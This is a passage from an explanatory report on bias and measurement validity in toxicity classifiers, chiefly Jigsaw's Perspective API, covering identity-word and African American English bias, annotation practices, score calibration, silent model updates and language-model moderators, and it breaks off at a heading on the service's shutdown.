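Other companies' classifiers still had the original problem years after Jigsaw described it. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. They found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. One of the four test sets was Civil Comments, so Jigsaw's data helped outsiders examine its competitors. Perspective wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless comments in that set, compared with 17% for OpenAI's service and 58% for a separate Google Cloud service. Perspective may have had an advantage because Jigsaw, its developer, had released those comments. On another set, mostly indirect hate, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless texts but missed 75% of hateful ones.

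A test published in November 2026 suggests that language models have the same problem. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, ran 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, through four general language models and four moderation models, mostly released in 2024. Members of the targeted groups had judged each use of a slur as either hateful or reclaimed, meaning that the group uses the word about itself in pride or friendship. The models' agreement with these annotators ranged from slightly below chance to weak, and was worst for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. WildGuard, a free moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its developers built it to check conversations with chatbots, so social media posts are an unfair test of it in general, but a site that used it to moderate comments would get this result.

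### Who could find the cause and who could fix it

Anyone who could submit sentences and compare scores could find the bias. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned such comparisons into a formal test, in which changing "Some people are gay" to "Some people are straight" should leave the score about the same. Larger tests were slow because Perspective accepted one query a second. Hartmann and colleagues needed two weeks of continuous requests to estimate how much each word contributed to its scores.

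Queries were much less useful for finding the cause. ConceptNet's blogger assumed that Perspective's biases came from word2vec, a ready-made table of word associations, and corrected this in April 2018 after hearing from Jigsaw. Jigsaw also attributed the high scores for names such as DeShawn to how the model handled words outside its vocabulary, which queries alone could not confirm. Engadget's reporter guessed correctly that the identity words were common in attacks, but could not check this. Röttger and colleagues note that such tests give only indirect evidence about causes.

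Anyone who could program could have used the labelled comments to count how often "gay" appeared in toxic ones, and then tried out a remedy. On its research site, Conversation AI, Jigsaw gives outside scrutiny as a main reason for opening the service and the datasets. But *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) reports that when Jigsaw posted code and data that September, it hoped programmers would build new features. The published account of the cause came from Jigsaw's own staff. Outsiders would also have seen only part of the material, because Jigsaw's list of public datasets does not include the comment archive that the New York Times gave it for developing Perspective.

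Only Jigsaw could retrain Perspective. In April 2018 ConceptNet's blogger complained that Jigsaw had merely changed the demo to show low scores as "not toxic". By March 2019 the retrained sixth version was available. Public criticism probably sped up the repair, though Jigsaw's researchers had the data and might eventually have found the fault themselves. None of these studies counted how many harmless comments newspapers hid before and after the retraining, so the benefit to affected users is inferred from test results.

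In the meantime, a newspaper could raise its threshold or have a person check the flagged comments. It could also adjust the scores as Baldini and colleagues did, if it had enough comments with identity labels. A reader whose comment had disappeared could only reword it or complain.

Sites replacing Perspective, which Jigsaw is retiring, can correct some language models by rewriting the policy the model is given. Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation to the policy for ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model. The model then recognised more of the reclaimed uses, and its scores for them fell by 0.13 on average. But its scores for hateful uses also fell, by 0.06 on average, so a site would let more real abuse through. WildGuard doesn't offer this option, but its weights are free to download, so a site with capable engineers could retrain it, which Perspective's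 customers could never do with Perspective.

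## Public hate-speech datasets and African American English

Jigsaw's annotators had labelled its comments correctly, but the selection of comments was flawed. Researchers who examined public collections of tweets found a fault in the labels themselves, involving African American English (AAE). AAE is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, used by many Black Americans and some other people. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday" and is not an insult. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

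To find out where such scores might come from, they turned to tweets that other researchers had labelled and published for training classifiers.

### Which tweets annotators called offensive

Sap and colleagues mainly used two collections of tweets, each known by its first author's name. The 24,783 Davidson tweets came from a search using terms from Hatebase, a public list of hate-speech vocabulary. At least three crowdworkers labelled each one as hate speech, offensive or neither. Five crowdworkers labelled each of the roughly 100,000 Founta tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or normal.

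Neither dataset includes the writers' dialect, so the researchers estimated it with a public model by Blodgett and colleagues, who had matched about 60 million tweets by location with census data on race. The model uses the words typical of each population to calculate how likely a tweet is to be in AAE or "white-aligned" English.

In the Davidson tweets, the probability that a tweet was in AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive", where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. In the Founta tweets, its correlation with "abusive" was 0.36. The Davidson label "hate speech" had almost no link with AAE (−0.06), so the annotators' harsher judgment of the dialect appeared in the milder category, "offensive". The researchers also removed all tweets containing a given word, one word at a time, and nearly all the correlations held. The exception was a weak link between AAE and "hateful"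 in the Founta tweets, which mostly disappeared when they removed tweets containing one reclaimed slur.

### From labels to classifiers

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. They tested each classifier on tweets they had held back from training and on two other public sets of tweets, one sorted by inferred dialect and the other by the race users had reported in a survey.

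| Result | Davidson: AAE or Black authors | Davidson: white-aligned or white authors | Founta: AAE or Black authors | Founta: white-aligned or white authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged as offensive or abusive (kept-back tweets, by dialect) | 46.3% | 9.0% | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Average probability of "offensive" or "abusive" (other tweets, by dialect) | 38.7% | 18.5% | 24.6% | 11.4% |
| Average probability of "offensive" or "abusive" (other tweets, by stated race) | 20.0% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 7.4% |

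The first row measures errors against the annotators' labels. The 46.3% are therefore AAE tweets that the annotators had not labelled offensive, so the classifier added its own errors to the bias already in the labels. It also failed to flag 7.9% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled offensive or hateful, compared with 1.1% of such AAE tweets.

Overall accuracy would have hidden all this, because the Davidson classifier correctly classified 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. Given its 46.3% false-positive rate on AAE tweets, annotators must have labelled at least 87% of the AAE test tweets offensive. Otherwise, the false positives alone would have pushed accuracy below 94.3%. A classifier that called nearly every AAE tweet offensive would score well on such a test. The 46.3% was also calculated from a small share of the AAE tweets, so the Founta figures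 are probably steadier.

In a parallel study, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five public collections. They then applied the classifiers to tweets by people who mostly used Black-aligned or white-aligned language. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifier put a larger share of Black-aligned than white-aligned tweets in a negative class such as "sexism" or "abusive". The gap was widest for the classifier trained on the Davidson tweets, a collection Davidson and Weber had helped create. It labeled 17.3% of Black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned tweets offensive.

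Access to the data also let researchers look for causes of the bias. Collecting tweets by searching for Hatebase terms had brought in a disproportionate amount of AAE, because some of those terms are common in the dialect. Of the crowdworkers who labelled the Founta tweets, 48% were in Venezuela, and nobody had checked whether they understood English well enough. Another collection was labelled by experts, who were feminist and anti-racist activists, but the classifier trained on it still labelled Black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones.

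Public data let outsiders notice even cruder problems. One of the five collections was the set of tweets that Bender and Friedman had described in a data statement. A single user had written 99% of the racist tweets in that set, according to earlier work that Sap and colleagues cite.

Davidson and colleagues advised against using any of the five datasets to take action against users. Platforms rarely disclose their training data, so it is hard to know which of them needed the advice or followed it.

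### Dialect that a model inferred

Most of these results depend on another model's estimates of dialect, which could make the reasoning circular. If Blodgett's model identifies AAE partly by swear words, and annotators mark swear words as offensive, then a correlation between the AAE and offensive labels is unsurprising and might have little to do with race. Davidson and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out.

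They tried to limit the effect of vocabulary differences by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with one common sexist insult, the Founta classifier labeled 7.4% of the Black-aligned ones and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. Most other gaps shrank, and a few reversed. Among tweets with a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed, the Davidson classifier labeled fewer of the Black-aligned ones (58%) than the white-aligned ones (65%) as hate speech, as one would hope. Differences in vocabulary therefore explain part of the original gap, but probably not all of it.

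The survey data is better evidence because 374 African American and 3,184 white participants had stated their own race. Tweets by the African American participants were still about 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as offensive as tweets by the white participants, compared with a ratio of about two for inferred dialect. If the dialect causes the flags, the gap should be smaller in the survey data, because many African Americans tweet in AAE only some of the time or never. But nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the comparison assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

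The effect may also be smaller in ordinary tweets than the published datasets suggest. In the Founta tweets, Perspective's score correlated with AAE at 0.45. In random samples of tweets not selected for abuse, the correlation was 0.06 with AAE and 0.04 with African American authorship.

### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues tested whether information about dialect or race would change how annotators judged AAE. They took 1,351 tweets from the two collections and had three separate groups of crowdworkers judge them again, with five judgments per tweet in each group. The control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its likely dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect.

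| Share of judgments of AAE tweets | Tweet only | Dialect given | Race given |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, this could offend someone" | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| "Yes, this offends me" | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the first answer. For the second, only the group told the author's race differed significantly from the control group.

The experiment shows that the labels depended on how the researchers asked the question. It is weaker evidence that ignorance of the dialect was the cause, because the instructions for both informed groups also gave workers a rule that certain words, including the suffix "-ass", count as harmless in AAE. About three-quarters of all the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that information about a text's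 author can also reinforce annotators' prejudices.

### Automatic debiasing against new labels

After finding the cause, researchers still needed a fix. Jigsaw could add harmless texts because it had a supply of them and trusted their labels. Correcting the AAE data would have required someone to decide again which of thousands of tweets were offensive, so researchers looked for ways to train a fair classifier on the old labels.

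Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested several of these methods on the Founta tweets. One method first trains a small model on dialect alone, then trains the main classifier alongside it so that the main classifier relies less on dialect. The researchers then discard the small model. Other methods train on only a third of the tweets, leaving out those that are too easy for a classifier, on the theory that easy examples contain the most misleading cues.

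For comparison, Zhou and colleagues relabelled some of the tweets with the help of GPT-3, a 2020 language model. They gave it four example translations and had it rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier classified the rewritten version of a "toxic" tweet as harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic, or 12%.

| Training data or method | AAE tweets wrongly flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | African American authors' tweets flagged | Ratio |
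|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 1.74 |
| Training alongside a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 1.67 |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.84 |
| AAE tweets relabelled | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 1.53 |

Training on the hardest tweets seemed partly successful in the first test, but the ratio got worse in the second, which used tweets by people who had stated their race. Relabelling did best in both tests. The automatic methods were limited because nothing in the data shows which labels are wrong. A classifier that learns to ignore an easy cue can still learn from a harmless greeting that someone labelled abusive.

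The wrong labels also distort test scores. When Zhou and colleagues relabelled the training data, the classifier's score on the main test fell from 92.3 to 91.6, but they note that the test labels contain the same bias, so a fairer classifier could have correct answers counted as errors.

They warn strongly against using their relabelling in practice, because GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE. When three of them checked 50 of the changed labels by hand, they agreed with 84% on average. A classifier trained on the relabelled data still flagged African American authors about one and a half times as often as white ones. They recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts as annotators for real use.

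### Annotators who disagree

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. White and Black participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, so changing the racial mix of annotators may not be a simple remedy.

Participants' beliefs mattered more, especially for posts that attacked Black people. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate such posts as less racist (correlation −0.57). Scores on the same scale correlated only weakly (0.09) with rating AAE posts as racist. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative and traditionalist participants found the AAE posts somewhat more offensive. These are group averages among volunteers, and the effects for AAE are too small to predict an individual annotator's ratings.

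Relabelling a dataset therefore requires someone to decide whose judgment the new labels will record, because there is no neutral label that careless annotators missed. A developer can write one policy and train annotators to apply it regardless of their own opinions, or keep each annotator's label and train the classifier to predict how much they disagree.

Suppose three of the newspaper's five annotators call the comment "I saw his ass at the council meeting" toxic. A majority vote labels it toxic and discards the other two opinions. If the developer keeps all five votes, the classifier can learn a value of 0.6, and the comment may stay up because the newspaper's threshold is 0.80. The votes would also show which posts annotators disagree about, and whether those who know the dialect are outvoted. Sap and colleagues favour modelling this disagreement and ask dataset makers to report annotators'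 identities and attitudes.

But the newspaper must still decide whether to hide the comment, and keeping the votes does not settle whose votes should count. Some would come from people who see nothing racist in attacks on Black people. The method also needs more annotators for each post, and publishing their beliefs could expose them.

The newspaper could adopt a policy that allows swear words if they insult nobody. Everyone would face the same rule, and a reader could quote it in a complaint. The experiment with informed annotators suggests that such instructions do change labels, but they may not change them enough. Many dataset makers had already given annotators detailed definitions, and the Davidson annotators had instructions not to judge a tweet by particular words, but the bias still appeared. A policy also imposes its writer's view of acceptable speech on communities with other norms.

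The written policy is the better basis for decisions about individual posts, because an affected user can check it and argue from it. The separate votes are most useful for testing the policy. If AAE speakers and other annotators apply the same rule to the same posts and reach different answers, the rule probably needs rewriting.

Neither approach resolves a case that Davidson and colleagues raise. A reclaimed slur can be friendly when Black friends use it with each other and abusive when a white user directs it at a Black user. The text is identical, so a site could treat the two differently only if it knew or guessed who was speaking.

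### Language models that avoid or judge the dialect

Bias in public labels can carry over into systems that aren't used for moderation. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to make GPT-2, a 2019 language model, write less toxic text. All four relied on labels from Civil Comments, the collection Jigsaw had released.

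They measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. Before any treatment, GPT-2's perplexity on harmless AAE tweets was about three times as high as on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English. At the strongest setting of one method, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers compared the treated models' continuations of 100 half-tweets with those of the original GPT-2. The treated models' text was less toxic, but their continuations of AAE were worse in topic, fluency and style than their continuations of white-aligned English.

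Xu and colleagues attribute this to labels that link AAE and mentions of minorities to toxicity. They had removed comments that 10% to 50% of annotators called toxic, so dropping the most disputed examples did not prevent the problem.

Newer models are still more likely to label AAE as toxic. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 language models early that year, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote 20 angry or frustrated messages in both standard English and AAE, keeping the content the same, and asked the models whether each was toxic. Eighteen of the 19 labeled the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average difference across all the models was about nine percentage points. Because the messages are paired, the comparison does not depend on a dialect detector or on assumptions about who writes more toxic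 text. The test is limited, however, because it used only 20 messages and Törnberg produced the AAE versions by applying a list of grammatical features.

All 19 models rated people with typically Black names slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, but rated people who wrote in AAE much less hireable. Törnberg suspects that developers corrected the bias that is easiest to test. An audit that only swapped names would miss the larger bias against AAE.

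Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, found that filters can also miss more harmful text in AAE than in standard English. They had a language model translate requests for images into five dialects, then ran them through image-request filters. NSFW-T, an open-source filter, wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard English and 32.4% in AAE. OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost no harmless requests in either, but it caught 30.0% of harmful requests in standard English and 26.9% in AAE. Image requests differ from comments, and no native speakers checked the translations. Still, a site that switched from a filter like NSFW-T to one like OpenAI's might stop silencing AAE speakers but protect them from abuse slightly less than it protects speakers of standard English.

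Kim and colleagues also retrained a filter of the same design as NSFW-T. When the training data contained only standard English, false positive rates for the dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 percentage points on average. When 1% of the training data was in dialect, the difference almost disappeared. Their translated requests kept the labels of the originals, so the harmless ones were labeled correctly, whereas annotators had often mislabeled harmless tweets in the 2017 and 2018 data.

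Language models now produce many such labels. Törnberg doubts that the usual check, comparing them with a small sample of human labels, would reveal the dialect bias. He adds that models rarely mention it when asked to justify a label.

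## Perspective API's toxicity score as a measurement

Adding harmless comments about gay people to the training data, or relabelling tweets in African American English, brings a classifier's scores closer to careful annotators' judgments, but it doesn't show whether the annotators were judging the right thing. Even if a developer published every comment, label and line of code behind a toxicity score, the score could still be a poor guide to which comments damage a discussion. Perspective, Jigsaw's comment-scoring service, is a good case for studying this problem because researchers have used it as a measuring instrument for years, and Jigsaw published enough for them to see much of how it was made.

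### From a concept to a score

Researchers cannot observe toxicity directly, as they can a person's height. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call such properties constructs and point out that researchers must infer them from observable signs. One of their examples is socioeconomic status. A researcher who measures it by income will underestimate the status of a wealthy artist who earns little, even if the income data are accurate.

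Mismatches like this can do serious harm. In American healthcare, software picked patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Costs depend on access to care as well as on illness, and Black patients' care cost less than that of white patients with similar needs. Only 18% of the patients that one such system picked were Black. More accurate cost predictions would not have closed the gap between Black and white patients.

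Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels between a loose idea and a number. For the newspaper's comment filter they would look like this:

| Level | In the newspaper's filter |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "toxic", from swearing to racism |
| Systematised concept (the construct) | An explicit definition that names observable signs of toxicity |
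| Measurement instrument | The annotation instructions, the annotators, their labels and the trained model |
| Measurement | The score of 0.83 for the comment about parking |

Readers whose comments have disappeared can argue about how toxicity is defined, such as whether swearing should count, but arguments about the instrument used to measure it mostly need specialists. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from a loose idea to an instrument, which leaves their choice of definition hidden in labels and code.

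### Tests of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. It is separate from reliability, which is the degree to which the same input gets the same result at different times. A program that judged teachers by their pupils' test results gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

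Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity, and all of them apply to a toxicity score:

| Aspect | Question for a toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the definition cover what people mean by toxicity, and do the labels follow the definition? |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with other measures of toxicity that researchers have already validated? |
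| Discriminant validity | Do the scores pick up something else, such as dialect? |
| Predictive validity | Do high scores predict related events, such as people leaving? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores bear out what researchers already know about toxicity? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to people when an organisation acts on the scores? |

Developers usually check a classifier by comparing its output with labels they kept back from training. This test can't reveal that the annotators labeled the wrong thing, because a classifier that repeats their mistake will still match their labels. Agreement with other classifiers can mislead in the same way. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of programs that predict reoffending from arrest records. The programs' scores will tend to agree with one another, even though arrests are not the same as crimes.

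### What counted as toxic

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, judged Perspective by these standards after reviewing 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers compared it with other classifiers in 83 of the papers. In 140, they used it to measure online discussion, filter language models' training data, or grade the models' output. The other 18 were critiques. The comparisons with other classifiers did little to show that the score measures toxicity, because some test labels measured something else, such as hate speech, and most of the rest came from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data.

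Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) quotes annotator instructions that instead cover a comment that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". The annotator template in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) has almost the same phrase. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that annotators could apply the label for rudeness alone or for the expected effect alone.

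Suppose that of 1,000 comments on the newspaper's site, 60 are rude, 40 would probably make someone leave, and 25 are both. Only those 25 are toxic under the public definition, but 60 + 40 − 25 = 75 are toxic under the annotation instructions. A classifier that learned the labels perfectly would flag three times as many comments as the definition covers. One of the extra 50 might be "This damn council has done it again", which is rude but unlikely to make anyone leave.

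A more charitable reading of "otherwise" is that Jigsaw assumed rude comments drive people away and wanted annotators to include any other comments that would. Even then, annotators did not need to consider whether a rude comment would make anyone leave.

Evidence on whether toxic comments drive people away is mixed. Jigsaw cited a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided against posting something after seeing someone harassed. But Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 field experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, and a Twitter study in which toxic conversations grew larger and deeper than others. Both sides may be right, because an insult can keep many onlookers reading while its target gives up, and total time spent would mostly reflect the onlookers. If so, the effect that defines toxicity depends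 on who is reading, and a single score for the text can't represent that difference.

People also disagree about which comments are toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, reports a survey of 17,280 people in which young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Annotators' beliefs also affect how they label comments, as they did with African American English.

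Existing research on toxic conversations can't easily resolve the dispute because much of it relied on Perspective's scores. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 1.25 million human-labeled news comments to test the common belief that toxicity rises as replies go deeper. They found that toxicity fell slightly, by 0.12 percentage points per level.

### Comments without their conversation

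Perspective scores each text in isolation. The crowdworkers who labelled its training data, at least ten for each comment, also saw comments without the surrounding conversation. Suppose one reader writes, "Someone should run that councillor over," and another replies, "I'll hold your coat." On its own, the reply is friendly. *A Study towards Contextual Understanding of Toxicity in Online Conversations* found that people judged a larger share of comments toxic when they had context. Context can also excuse a comment, as when someone repeats an insult to object to it.

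Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation. A threat at the end of a long comment could therefore have got past the filter.

### What a score of 0.8 means

Jigsaw described the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. But a newspaper can't assume that four out of five comments with a score of 0.8 will be toxic, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, and real comment sections contain a much smaller share. Only 7.6% of Yue and Vance's news comments were called toxic by at least half of the raters.

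Suppose 80% of comments that score 0.8 are toxic when toxic and harmless comments are equally common overall. Toxic comments with that score then outnumber harmless ones by four to one. In a stream where 5% of comments are toxic, harmless comments are 19 times as common as toxic ones, so the ratio becomes 4 to 19. The chance that a comment with a score of 0.8 in that stream is toxic is 4/23, or about 17%.

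For a score *s* and a base rate *b*, the chance is *sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)], which gives these values:

| Score | 5% of comments toxic | 7.6% toxic | 20% toxic | 50% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 8% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 11% | 16% | 37% | 70% |
| 0.80 | 17% | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 32% | 43% | 69% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 89% | 96% | 99% |

A comment that scores 0.5 is no more likely to be toxic than one picked at random from the same site. Yet *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers have generally set their thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7. If 5% of the comments on a newspaper's site were toxic, the newspaper would need a threshold of about 0.987 to be 80% sure that each comment it hid was toxic.

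The calculation assumes that only the mix of toxic and harmless comments differs between Jigsaw's dataset and the newspaper's site. It may also make the score seem more reliable than it is, since Hartmann and colleagues consider it uncalibrated, meaning that it doesn't correspond to any real frequency. Moderators who only sort comments by score are unaffected, because the normalisation leaves the order unchanged. A newspaper can also label some of its own comments and use them to choose a threshold. Jigsaw disclosed the normalisation in its release notes, so outsiders who read them had what they needed to avoid the mistake.

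### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, which is how it reduced the bias against identity words. It announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all and that scores might change without notice. Users could not keep using an old version.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old texts. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Researchers give a language model the first part of each sentence, the prompt, and check whether it continues with something toxic. When the prompts had first been scored, by September 2020, 21,744 were above 0.5. In February 2023, 11,676 were, a fall of 46% (49% in the paper's text). About 10,000 prompts no longer counted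 as toxic and 232 newly did, although their text had not changed.

The change also affected HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models. HELM scored each model's output around the time the model was added, so its ranking compared scores from different versions of Perspective. HELM had been running for only about six months, but when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of all 37 models, the share of output rated toxic changed for 13 of them, and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, moved from 35th place to 23rd, though its text was the same. The least toxic models roughly kept their places, so the change would have made little difference to anyone choosing a model from the top of the ranking.

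Retraining could also change what happened to the people whose comments were scored. The average score of the prompts fell from 0.29 to 0.19. If the scores of the newspaper's comments shifted in the same way, a threshold of 0.80 would have hidden fewer of them in 2023 than in 2020, without any decision by the newspaper. The newer scores may well have been better, but a reader whose comment was hidden in 2020, and who saw a similar one stay up in 2023, could not have found out whether the newspaper had changed its policy or Jigsaw had changed its model.

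### Political incivility and other languages

Researchers often used the toxicity score to measure other things, such as incivility. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) used Perspective's definition of toxicity, called it "reasonable to assume" that a toxicity classifier could identify political incivility, and counted tweets by American legislators as uncivil if they scored above 0.82. The study scored the tweets with Detoxify, a free alternative to Perspective trained on Jigsaw's public data. It chose its threshold by checking tweets by hand, which many other studies did not do.

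Researchers who tested this assumption on Perspective found little support for it. Hartmann and colleagues report a 2025 study by Gervais, Dye and Chin that compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with human judgments of incivility. At the best possible threshold, Perspective reached an F1 of 0.33. F1 combines the share of uncivil tweets that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A classifier that found a third of the uncivil tweets and was right in a third of its flags would get the same score as Perspective.

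*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) explains part of the failure. People saw clear differences in civility between three American news programmes, but Perspective's scores did not reliably distinguish them. The scores were noisy in the range from civil to borderline, where much political talk falls. This noise is a bigger problem for a researcher comparing averages than for a moderator looking for the worst comments of the day.

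Perspective's scores also varied by language. Nogara and colleagues scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and found a median of 0.132, which fell to 0.012 after machine translation into English. The scores of Italian tweets barely changed after translation, which suggests that the drop did not happen simply because translation softens insults. On average, a site would have moderated about four times as many tweets in German as in their English versions. Perspective could also score text in other languages too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

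Nogara and colleagues tried to find the cause of the German scores. A few values, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, which suggests a malfunction. Letters such as ä and ü did not cause the pattern, since tweets without them showed it too. The researchers also could not trace it to particular words, and they could not investigate further because they did not have the model or its training data.

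### What fuller disclosure would change

Jigsaw could have prevented or explained some of these faults by publishing more. Others persisted even though they were already visible in what it had published.

| Fault | What further disclosure would add | What would remain to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Scores changed without notice | A dated list of versions, and old weights for repeating old results | Sites would have to reset their thresholds |
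| German texts scored too high | Data and weights in which to look for the cause | Jigsaw would have to retrain the model |
| Nobody knows who the annotators were | Whose judgment the score reflects | Someone would have to decide whose judgment should count |
| Labels were looser than the definition | Little, because the instructions were public | Annotators would have to label the comments again |
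| The model saw no context | Little, because Jigsaw had said so | Annotators would have to judge whole conversations |
| The definition relies on people leaving | Nothing | Someone would have to choose a better definition or defend this one |

If Jigsaw had released everything, including the weights of every version and the background of every annotator, a researcher could have established exactly why "This damn council has done it again" got a high score. If the score was high because annotators had followed their instructions and marked rude comments as toxic, there would have been no error in the code or data to correct. The release would not have settled whether a newspaper should hide rude comments that drive nobody away, because that is a question about values.

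Disclosure still helps with that question, though less directly. Outsiders who have the texts can relabel them using another definition and train a different classifier. An affected user can also quote Jigsaw's public definition to defend a comment that was rude but drove nobody away.

A narrower construct can also make validation easier. The New York Times gave Jigsaw 16 million moderated comments, which Jigsaw used to build a separate score for how likely the paper's moderators are to reject a comment. Anyone with access to the moderators' decisions can check the score against them. But the score reflects those moderators' standards, and Rieder and Skop report that other news sites use it too, so a small local paper might end up applying the New York Times's standards to its own comments.

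The consequences of the scores depended on how sites used them. Jigsaw discouraged fully automated moderation, saying that machine learning always makes some mistakes, and advised against using scores to judge a person's character. The newspaper in the example would be ignoring the advice against full automation, since it hides every comment above 0.80 without a human check. The Spanish newspaper El País instead warned commenters about a high score before they posted.

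### The case for Jigsaw

Jigsaw disclosed more than its competitors did. It published model cards, guidance on thresholds, papers on its methods, training corpora and tests for bias in its own models. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that Jigsaw also released the individual annotations for the Civil Comments data so that others could study disagreement between annotators. Jigsaw's list of publications includes a study showing that annotators' identity affects how they label comments about identity. Its disclosures about the live service had gaps. Rieder and Skop never got a clear account of the proprietary data behind the main toxicity score, and in 2021 they found only one public model card, for English.

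Hartmann and colleagues concede that this openness distorts the comparison. They had far more material on Perspective than on any closed competitor, and they warn readers not to take the amount of criticism as evidence that Perspective was worse. They also admit that their paper may neglect situations in which it worked well. In tests on realistic samples of posts, Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but still beat the academic models.

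The alternatives to Perspective share many of its faults. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's construct because it was trained on Jigsaw's labels. OpenAI's moderation service has a fixed list of thirteen categories, and OpenAI can change the model without changing its name. Free moderation models such as Llama Guard let the user write the definition, which makes the construct explicit, but its quality depends on whoever writes the prompt.

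General language models can introduce a new error by treating the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small current model from Anthropic, labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that most raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those with four or more uses of "you" or a related word. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Since people say "you" more often when they reply to each other, the model's labels wrongly showed toxicity rising with the depth of a conversation.

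All seven language models in the study over-flagged "you". Five have public weights, and the developer of one of these, OLMo 2, also publishes its training data. Yue and Vance found the fault by comparing the models' output with human labels, which works just as well with a closed model. They recommend having people label a carefully chosen sample and using those labels to correct the model's results. In their tests, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false finding about depth.

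Researchers can at least state what they measured. A revised version of *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) lists the exact version of GPT-4.1 used, the date of the run (23 May 2026) and the model's full instructions, which count criticism of policies as civil and insults as uncivil.

### The shutdown

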